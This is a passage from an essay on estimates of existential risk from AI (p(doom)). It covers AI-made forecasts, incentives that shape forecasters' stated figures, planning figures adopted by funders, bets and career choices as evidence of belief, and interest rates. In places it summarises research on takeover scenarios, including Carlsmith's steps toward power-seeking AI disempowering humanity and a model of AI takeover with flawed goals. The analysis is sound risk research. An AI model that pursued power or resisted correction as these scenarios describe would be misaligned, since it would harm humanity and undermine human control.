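In September 2026 the institute began publishing risk forecasts made by AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, which takes the median of forecasts from four leading models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the institute repeats the exercise weekly. The launch figures for a catastrophe that AI causes and that kills at least a tenth of humanity were higher than those from the institute's panel of human experts:

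| AI-caused catastrophe | AI models, September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

A language model's figure may still reflect people's social motives, even though the model has no colleagues to impress or shares to sell. Models learn from human writing, which includes years of argument about p(doom), and their web searches can turn up the same famous figures that people repeat socially. All four models at launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had worked separately. They also didn't agree very closely, with figures for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

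AI forecasters have earned some trust on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin that could easily have been due to chance. However, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year.

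AIRO also covers smaller disasters, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Forecasts of these could be scored because people would survive to check them. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from losses we can observe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the human panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

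It isn't obvious how such an event should change anyone's p(doom). It would show that safeguards can fail, which is a reason to raise the figure. But some of the panel's forecasters expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity, in which case an early disaster could make a later one less likely. A forecaster might predict every small incident correctly and still be wrong about whether those incidents make a large disaster more or less likely.

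Even professional forecasters can be careless with other people's figures. The launch post for AIRO says Amodei estimated a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but his figure also covered other outcomes.

### Rewards for reputation and for winning

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) explains why forecasters who care about their careers may not say what they believe, even when everybody can check the results. Suppose an economist's private information points to a very unusual year, and her employer will later compare her forecast with the outcome to judge how well informed she is. She knows that the outcome will probably be closer to the consensus than her information suggests, so if her employer takes forecasts at face value, she does better by moving her forecast towards the consensus. Once employers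 expect this, they read forecasts more sceptically and learn less from them, as in the model of the executive and the legislator.

Contests that reward only the best forecaster have the opposite effect. Forecasters who agree with the crowd and turn out to be right have to share the prize, so they have an incentive to give a different forecast.

Suppose 100 people all think there is a 10 per cent chance of some event, and a prize goes to whoever has the best score, with ties settled by lot. If they all say 10 per cent, each has one chance in 100 of winning. But someone who says 9 would win outright if the event didn't happen, which is 90 per cent likely. Others would then undercut her. This stops when 90 people say 0 per cent and 10 say 100. Each person then has one chance in 100 of winning (0.9 ÷ 90 for those who say 0, and 0.1 ÷ 10 for those who say 100). Nobody can do better by switching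 sides, and anyone who honestly says 10 per cent is certain to lose.

An outsider would see two camps that disagree completely, although all 100 people have the same credence. The average of their figures would still be 10 per cent, so the crowd would be informative even though no single member was. The public argument about p(doom) is somewhat like this. Journalists and podcast hosts have limited space, and they are more likely to give it to somebody who says 0 or 99.99 per cent than to somebody who says 7. A researcher who mainly wants her colleagues' respect has the economist's incentive to stay close to what they say. In both cases, speakers are rewarded when they state the figure, long before anybody can score it.

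### From near questions to a distant one

Good calibration on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. Researchers would need something like a hundred comparable questions to tell the experts' 3 per cent from the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by results alone, and extinction from AI by 2100 is only one. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in a hundred independent cases would be about 5 per cent if each had a 3 per cent probability, and 68 per cent if each had a 0.38 per cent probability.

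A forecaster's record can still support part of a p(doom). Mara's 8 per cent for extinction by 2100 combines an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of extinction if they do. A long run of accurate forecasts about AI's abilities would be a good reason to trust her first estimate, but would leave the second almost untested. The expert panel's figures show how much expectations about AI progress can matter. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. People who underestimated progress therefore have reason to raise their p(doom), even if they think advanced AI would be no more dangerous than they did before.

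The second part also depends on how governments and companies respond, which is harder to predict than benchmark scores. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews predictions from Daniel Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like". The technical predictions held up well, but the political ones mostly did not. This record is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously on how quickly AI will advance. But his 70 to 80 per cent also rests on judgements about politics and about whether anyone can control the result, which his record supports much less.

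Better near-term questions would help settle who is right about 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so those results could do little to settle their disagreement. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk.

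In 2030 the institute will settle one of the tournament's questions by checking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either answer would be evidence about how fast AI is advancing, but would give very little evidence about whether people can control it.

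## A figure adopted for planning: accepting a probability without believing it

A charity that must allocate its money this year needs a probability to plan with before anyone can know whose forecast for 2100 is right. It may adopt a figure that nobody on its staff quite believes. Some of the best-known p(doom) figures come from people who wanted to help with decisions like this.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He compared natural and man-made dangers so that readers could judge which deserve most attention, and put the total risk at one in six. Ord called these his best estimates but warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk he assigned to AI could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent.

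In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely it was that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and built his figure from the probabilities of six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
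|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| A safe version is much harder to build than an unsafe one that looks attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
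| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and thought he would probably add a point or two for disasters that don't involve every step. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Modest changes to the steps are enough to produce a rise that large, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12 per cent. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

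*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the breakdown may bias people towards low figures because it asks what would have to happen for humanity to suffer a catastrophe, when people could also ask what would have to happen for humanity to become safe. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. But he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps by then, so this is a weak check.

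Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought they conveyed his views better than phrases such as "significant risk" and made it easier to disagree productively. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that announced the work, he described the views as personal, rough and unstable, and not those of his employer, Open Philanthropy. So the 5 per cent was what he believed, however loosely. Open Philanthropy could have used the same figure to plan its grants even if nobody else there believed it.

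### Scenario values in an economic model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use probabilities that they explicitly don't offer as predictions. They divide p(doom) into four parts:

- *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives.
- *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions.
- *p*₃ is the chance that an AI that takes over has goals that conflict with human flourishing from the start.
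- *p*₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals can't correct them if they later turn out to be flawed.

Doom can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong later:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Growiec and Prettner then chose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's published figures, and warned readers not to attribute the values to those people. The last column here follows from the same values.

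| Published figure | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | p(doom) | Takeover that goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| Amodei, 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Musk, 10–20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.2% | 64.8% |

In their model, explosive economic growth that benefits people requires a takeover by AI with good, correctable goals. The three rows have similar p(doom) figures, but that kind of growth is ten times as likely in the last row as in the first. A planner who knew only the p(doom) could not weigh the risk against the chance of that growth.

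Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity should tolerate. Let *W*₀ be the value of a future without an AI takeover, in which the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year, and *W*ₐ the value of one in which good AI makes it grow by 30 per cent. If extinction has a value of zero, the planner is indifferent when *W*₀ = (1 − *p*)*W*ₐ, so the highest tolerable risk is

*p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ

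Under their preferred assumptions, getting richer improves life by less and less, up to a ceiling. The ordinary future is therefore already worth 99.72 per cent as much as the rich one, so the planner should tolerate a risk of no more than 0.28 per cent. If they assume instead that every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, there is no ceiling, and the tolerable risk rises to 45 per cent. Whether p(doom) is 5 or 20 per cent thus matters less to the decision than how much people gain from being extremely rich.

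### What it means to accept something

Philosophers use "acceptance" in several related ways. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen says a physicist can accept a theory and work within it while believing only that it is right about what people can observe, so she can stay agnostic about whether electrons exist. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker uses the word more broadly, to mean treating a claim as true for some purpose and ignoring the possibility that it is false. Believing and assuming are both ways of accepting in this sense.

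L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) draws a sharper distinction between belief, a feeling that people have passively, and acceptance, a policy that they actively adopt. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror who feels sure that the defendant did it may still accept that he is not guilty, because the court has excluded the evidence that convinced her.

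*Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) is mainly about planning. In one example, a person has to decide whether to do some building work all at once or in two stages, without knowing exactly what the subcontractors will charge. To avoid running out of money, she takes it for granted that each will charge the top of his estimate. She would reason differently if someone offered her a bet on who could guess the total cost most closely.

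She chose her planning figure, whereas people can't simply choose what to believe. She uses it for the building plan but not for the bet. She adopted it because running out of money would be awful, which is no evidence of what subcontractors charge. She also doesn't have to reconcile it with everything else she thinks, such as her suspicion that the plumber will be cheap. But she isn't pretending, because she will sign real contracts based on it.

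People have little control over what they believe, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers illustrates. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he admits that he had resisted thinking hard about the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He could choose whether to read the arguments, but not what he would believe after reading them. If he had only had to accept 30 per cent as a figure for a spreadsheet, he would not have had this reason to avoid them.

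Jacob Tsimerman, who announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about it. He reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

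The arithmetic is right if 0.1 per cent means 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If mathematicians instead removed one thousandth of a 10 per cent risk, the expected saving would be 820,000 lives. Gowers's sum assumes only that the risk is at least 0.1 per cent and that mathematicians can lower it by that much, so it doesn't include a p(doom). The second assumption is much more doubtful, and even Tsimerman expects something like an international treaty to make far more difference. But a person can accept that the work is worth doing with hardly any view about how likely extinction is.

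### A funder adopts 10 per cent

Suppose the directors of a foundation believe that the risk of extinction from AI this century is somewhere between 1 and 30 per cent, but can't say which values in that range are more likely. Their staff all need to use the same figure for this year's budget, so the directors adopt 10 per cent, a round number close to Ord's estimate.

Two safety projects each need $100 million. Project A would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, and Project B one fifty-thousandth, however large the risk is. The foundation could instead spend $100 million on health programmes that save one life per $5,000, or 20,000 lives in total. This table gives the expected number of lives each safety project would save, counting only the 8 billion people alive now.

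| | If the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% | Beats health spending above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 8,000 | 80,000 | 240,000 | 2.5% |
| Project B | 1,600 | 16,000 | 48,000 | 12.5% |

If the directors adopt 10 per cent as the chance of human extinction by AI, they should fund A and turn down B. Their staff must also use 90 per cent for the chance that humanity avoids it, and can't raise the extinction figure to 20 per cent for a project they like.

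Adopting the figure doesn't oblige the directors to bet at odds of nine to one, and they shouldn't answer "10 per cent" if a survey asks what they believe. Another foundation would be wrong to average their 10 per cent with its own estimate, because the directors didn't choose the number as a summary of evidence. Some funders do mean their figures as credences. A prize announcement quoted in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk* defines its probabilities as the odds at which the organisers would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against.

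The directors should drop the 10 per cent figure whenever a decision depends on that exact number. Project A beats health spending over nearly their whole range, so it hardly matters whether they use 5 per cent or 20. But they turned down B only because they had picked 10 per cent and not 15, so for B they need to go back to the full range and argue about it. They should also drop the figure if new evidence puts it outside their range, or if they face a decision they can't reverse, such as spending the whole endowment. Otherwise they should drop it when the budget ends.

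A fixed 10 per cent is also useless for deciding whether to pay for research into how large the risk is, because it leaves nothing to find out and so makes the research look worthless. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, thinks funders should spend significantly more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Suppose there is a 69 per cent chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a 31 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent. The average is still about 10 per cent. If a study could reveal which it was, the directors could fund B in the high-risk case and save 48,000 people where health spending would have saved 20,000. The expected gain is 0.31 × 28,000, or about 8,700 lives, as many as $43 million of health spending would save.

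### Whether credences are enough

The Bayesian philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought people could do without acceptance, because someone who knows how likely each outcome is and how much she values it can work out what to do. In a 1956 paper, he discussed whether a scientist should accept that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The answer depends on how the vaccine will be used, since people should demand more certainty if it is for children than if it is for animals. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it.

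This also works for the building project. The planner can assign a probability to each possible cost, notice that running out of money would be much worse than having some left over, and choose two stages for that reason. She doesn't have to take any particular cost for granted. Another of Bratman's examples is even easier for a Bayesian to explain. A man thinks his chair and his ladder are equally likely to be in good condition and would bet on both at the same odds, but when he uses them, he takes only the chair's condition for granted. Falling off a ladder hurts more, so the ladder is worth checking even though his credence is the same for both.

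Jeffrey's approach also shows that people who use planning figures risk counting caution twice. If directors adopted 30 per cent "to be on the safe side" and then multiplied it by 8 billion lives, they would be allowing for the severity of extinction both times. Project B would now rank above health spending, although nobody had learned anything new about AI.

But Jeffrey's method requires a single credence, and the directors have only a wide range of the kind Hinton's remarks suggest. A foundation's employees may also have different credences, while its budget has to be based on one number. A Bayesian could approve of adopting a figure in these circumstances if a more careful calculation would take more effort than it was worth.

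It is less clear what the directors accept. Cohen thought acceptance was all or nothing. On that view, they accept the proposition that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, much as they might accept that a die has a one in six chance of landing on a six. Alternatively, they might use 10 per cent as though it were their credence. The two interpretations differ in how the directors should respond to evidence. Someone who takes it as given that a die is fair doesn't change the one in six after rolling a six. But if the directors treat 10 per cent as a credence and then get evidence that is twice as likely if the world is heading for extinction as if it isn't, they should raise it to about 18 per cent.

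Cresto's *Belief and contextual acceptance* develops a model closer to the second option, in which people can rationally and deliberately shift their probabilities. That seems the better way to understand a p(doom) used for planning, since nobody knows of any mechanism that fixes the chance of extinction by AI in the way a die's shape fixes the chance of rolling a six. The directors could often avoid the problem by accepting a less specific claim. To fund Project A, they need only accept that the risk is above 2.5 per cent.

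### How a working figure becomes a belief

Once a number is public, people tend to forget why somebody chose it. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Hubinger did say that he personally believed his figure, so his audience could only be wrong about how much evidence supported it. People who mistake a planning figure for an expert estimate will also wrongly assume that the speaker believes it.

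The deadline attached to a figure can change too. Hubinger's was ten years away. Less than two weeks after his post, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put it four years away and asked in its headline whether to invest in a pension. Shendruk, who attacked the figure as "a hunch with a percent sign", also moved the deadline to 2030. Both may have confused it with Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would mean only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030, so anyone who used the headline for planning would assume more than twice that risk.

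Even careful authors can lose track of where a figure came from, as Growiec and Prettner do when they write that a planner who took Yann LeCun's low estimate would still give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk. In that calculation they treat an AI takeover as certain and set *p*₃ and *p*₄ at 0.01, which makes the risk of doom about 2 per cent. LeCun's figure is below 0.01 per cent, and the values they had chosen earlier to match it included only a 1 per cent chance of a takeover. Their result therefore applies to someone who thinks the risk is at least 200 times higher than LeCun does.

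People can also come to believe a number because they have been using it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune for participants and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Although everybody could see that the number came from a wheel, the median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. Similarly, employees who type "10%" into spreadsheets all year may start to feel that 10 per cent is about right, even if they attended the meeting where the directors picked it.

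### Whether governments should use these figures

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. She can base it on similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can derive it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and politics. Or she can rely on her own judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

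A good record on other questions doesn't solve this, they argue, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, confidently telling them apart by logarithmic score would take around a hundred million forecasts. The number is so large partly because the events differ and because only one in a hundred has a probability below 1 per cent. If both forecast the same events, all with probabilities below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about comparable disasters, so the smaller number doesn't answer the objection.

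Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens particular companies and researchers, and owes them a better explanation than "an expert said 10 per cent". This objection doesn't apply to the foundation, which is spending its own money, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

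One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it would increase the risk, as they also claim. The reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do well if the risk is high. This is a strong reply, because a government that rejects every policy that would waste money if the risk were negligible is in practice planning as though it were negligible. That is also a working figure, and the government owes an explanation to people who think they may die because of it.

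Another reader raised a problem that is harder to answer, which is that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and so what would happen without it. For asteroids, they can calculate what the risk would be if nobody acted, but AI has no such baseline because people create the danger and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The foundation has the same problem, because its calculation depends as much on the claim that Project A removes one ten-thousandth of the risk as on the 10 per cent, and the directors have even less evidence for that claim.

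The Stern Review of the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned and published in 2006, adopted a working figure of a 0.1 per cent chance each year that humanity would cease to exist, or nearly 10 per cent over a century. There were no past human extinctions to base the figure on. The review used it to decide how much weight to give people in the distant future. Because the review stated the assumption openly, other economists could replace it with their own and see how the conclusions changed.

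A government could do the same with AI by publishing the lowest risk at which a policy would be worth adopting. People who reject any particular p(doom) could still judge whether the risk is above that level. This works well when the level is very low or very high, but badly for the choice Growiec and Prettner analyse. Their limit of 0.28 per cent falls between the 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent that Narayanan and Kapoor give as examples of what policymakers might believe. Adopting either figure for planning would therefore determine the choice without giving anyone a reason to think it was right.

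## The Yudkowsky–Caplan bet and other conduct that might reveal a credence

A foundation can announce the figure it assumes for planning, but individuals rarely do, so people who doubt someone's stated p(doom) often try to infer the speaker's credence from their financial and career decisions. The best-known case is a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI fanciful and had won all his previous public bets.

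Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200 plus inflation unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, even if AI has taken over everything else. He also wins if somebody in control of an AI destroys the world on purpose.

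Caplan had to pay first because nobody can collect a debt after extinction. If the two men had agreed to settle up in 2030, Yudkowsky would have owed money if he was wrong and collected nothing if he was right. Because Caplan paid the $100 in advance, Yudkowsky can spend it before any extinction.

### What the $100 reveals

Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world by the deadline, and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. Yudkowsky gets $100 for certain, and has a 1 − *p* chance of having to pay back $200 thirteen years later. He breaks even when

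100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹³

| Real interest rate | Chance of doom by 2030 at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |

A person could sensibly take Yudkowsky's side with a credence of 60 per cent or of 7 per cent, depending on what else they could do with the money. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent, since $100 doubles in 13 years at that rate. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, because nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

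We can't infer much about Caplan's credence either. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, the bet favours him if the chance that Yudkowsky pays is above 65 per cent. He could have shown much more confidence by asking for a smaller repayment. Someone who shared Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 per cent, and trusted Yudkowsky to pay, should have accepted $129.37, about one cent of which would compensate for the risk of doom.

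Yudkowsky's published p(doom) of above 95 per cent is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, whereas the bet is about whether doom comes before 2030. His 2025 book with Nate Soares has the main condition in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and understanding. They don't say when this will happen. To break even on the bet at 2 per cent interest, someone who put the conditional risk at 95 per cent would also have to think there was a 37 per cent chance of superintelligence before 2030. In 2017 a person could easily have agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but turned the bet down because they thought superintelligence was less likely than that to arrive in time.

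Yudkowsky also had an odd reason for betting. He explained in a comment that Caplan kept winning his bets, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. Yudkowsky himself had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the Go program AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol and one on Donald Trump's election. He emphasised that the bet with Caplan didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that lasting until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for, which suggests he was already worried about dates that close.

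Another commenter described a smaller bet that comes nearer to testing the 95 per cent. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000 plus inflation if somebody creates a superintelligence that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, he breaks even if the chance of having to pay is 1 per cent. If he was sure that somebody would build such an AI, he would need to be 99 per cent sure that it would destroy the world to break even. If he thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that anybody would build it, 95 per cent would be enough.

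### Larger bets and other motives

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, took $250 and promised to repay $500 plus inflation in 2030. This bet lasts less than four years, so interest matters much less than in the bet with Yudkowsky. Colbourn breaks even with a credence of about 46 per cent at a 2 per cent interest rate, or about 40 per cent at a 5 per cent rate. If he were only trying to make money, his acceptance would be good evidence of a high credence.

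But he probably wasn't, judging by a larger bet he had made two years earlier. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, which Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn said he thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and about 90 per cent likely to lead to doom. In the comments, he put the chance of not having to repay at 50 per cent, which would make the bet roughly break even before interest.

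Colbourn's main motive was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same money in 2028. On that view, the bet would have been worth making even if he thought there was no chance of extinction by 2028. The €10,000 is good evidence that he cares about stopping AI development, but it doesn't help anyone check his 50 per cent estimate. One commenter complained that people who make losing bets for publicity make it harder to use bets as evidence of belief.

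Grilo's credence is equally hard to infer. He put the chance of human extinction at one in ten million a year, but calculated that he needed to recover only 60 per cent of the promised money to do as well as he would have by investing in shares. Someone who was certain that Colbourn would pay if he could might therefore have taken Grilo's side with a p(doom) as high as 39 per cent.

Other commenters said Colbourn should have borrowed the money instead, since repaying a €10,000 loan might cost about €15,000. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that a loan wouldn't attract the same attention. Caplan remarks that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. Colbourn was in effect borrowing, but he wanted the money for a campaign to prevent AI doom.

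Large bets are also hard to secure. Grilo would like to know that Colbourn will have the €20,000. But if Colbourn had to lock it in an account, he would gain €10,000 and lose the use of €20,000 before the end of the world. He would do better to give €10,000 of his own to PauseAI. Using a house as security would avoid this, because he could keep living in it or renting it out, but Colbourn had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. So the sceptic must either trust the pessimist or ask for a guarantee that makes the bet pointless for the pessimist.

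### Giving up shares and continuing to build

Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more than Colbourn. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, even though refusing could cost him shares he had already earned, worth about $1.7 million according to the NZ Herald. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that he had given up about 85% of his family's wealth. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI later dropped such clauses and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He couldn't count on that when he refused, so it doesn't make his decision any less sincere.

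The sacrifice would also have been smaller for a worried person than for someone pretending to be worried, which is a condition for a good signal in Michael Spence's theory. If Kokotajlo thought there was a 70 per cent chance that everyone would die before he could spend the money, $1.7 million was worth about $510,000 to him. To someone who put the chance at 1 per cent, it would have been worth about $1.68 million. The same reasoning applies to Jacob Coxon, who according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested.

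But Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. Someone with a p(doom) of 5 per cent might want that just as much, since a one in 20 chance of killing everyone is a very good reason to criticise a company. Someone who was mainly worried about a concentration of power, or who objected on principle to buying people's silence, might want it too.

Executives who state high figures and go on building AI seem to act against their stated beliefs. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. People often take such conduct as proof that the speaker doesn't believe the number. But the speaker may believe it and keep building because one company can't stop the race by dropping out.

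Suppose one executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent if her company keeps building AI and 27 per cent if it closes, because less careful companies would take its place. To reduce the risk, she should keep building. Another executive puts the chances at 2 per cent and 1 per cent, so to reduce the risk he should close his company, even though his p(doom) is far lower than hers. The decision to keep building therefore shows, at most, whether executives think their company lowers or raises the risk.

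It may not even show that, because an executive could believe that the company adds to the danger and still think the benefits of AI are worth it. Under one of Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, a planner should tolerate a risk as high as 45 per cent. Or the executive may value wealth and status enough to do work they believe is harmful, as other people have done.

### Pensions and interest rates

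Wong (2025) reports in *The Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Soares doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Not saving is a private decision with real consequences, so it is more informative about what he believes than a figure stated at a party.

Suppose that Mara's life has two equally long parts, work and retirement. She lives only on her savings in retirement, and each doubling of her spending is worth the same to her in either part. If *s* is her chance of living to retire, she does best by saving a share *s* ÷ (1 + *s*) of her earnings.

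| Chance of doom before she retires | Share of earnings to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

A p(doom) of 20 per cent should therefore barely affect her pension. Saving nothing makes sense only if she is almost certain of doom or has some other reason. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave *The Atlantic* one such reason, which was that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use a pension, if people were still around. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, disputes Musk's prediction that AI will make people so rich within a decade or two that they won't need to save. An empty pension account is therefore consistent with expecting either extinction or paradise. (Plenty of people with no opinion about AI don't save enough either.)

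If most people expected extinction or paradise, the effect should be visible in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and that people who expect to be much richer would rather spend some of that wealth now. In both cases they save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge more. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly

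*r* = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the rate is 3 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, adds about 2.2 percentage points. If everyone expected AI to make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, the rate would be 31 per cent.

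Chow and his colleagues tested whether real interest rates were linked to growth, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, though they acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. They found similar results using surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries.

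When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Investor error looks like a better explanation now than it did then, because most forecasters have underestimated progress.

Two years later the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, investors reacted to the new models by expecting less growth, less danger or both. That is hard to reconcile with what AI researchers were saying at the time.

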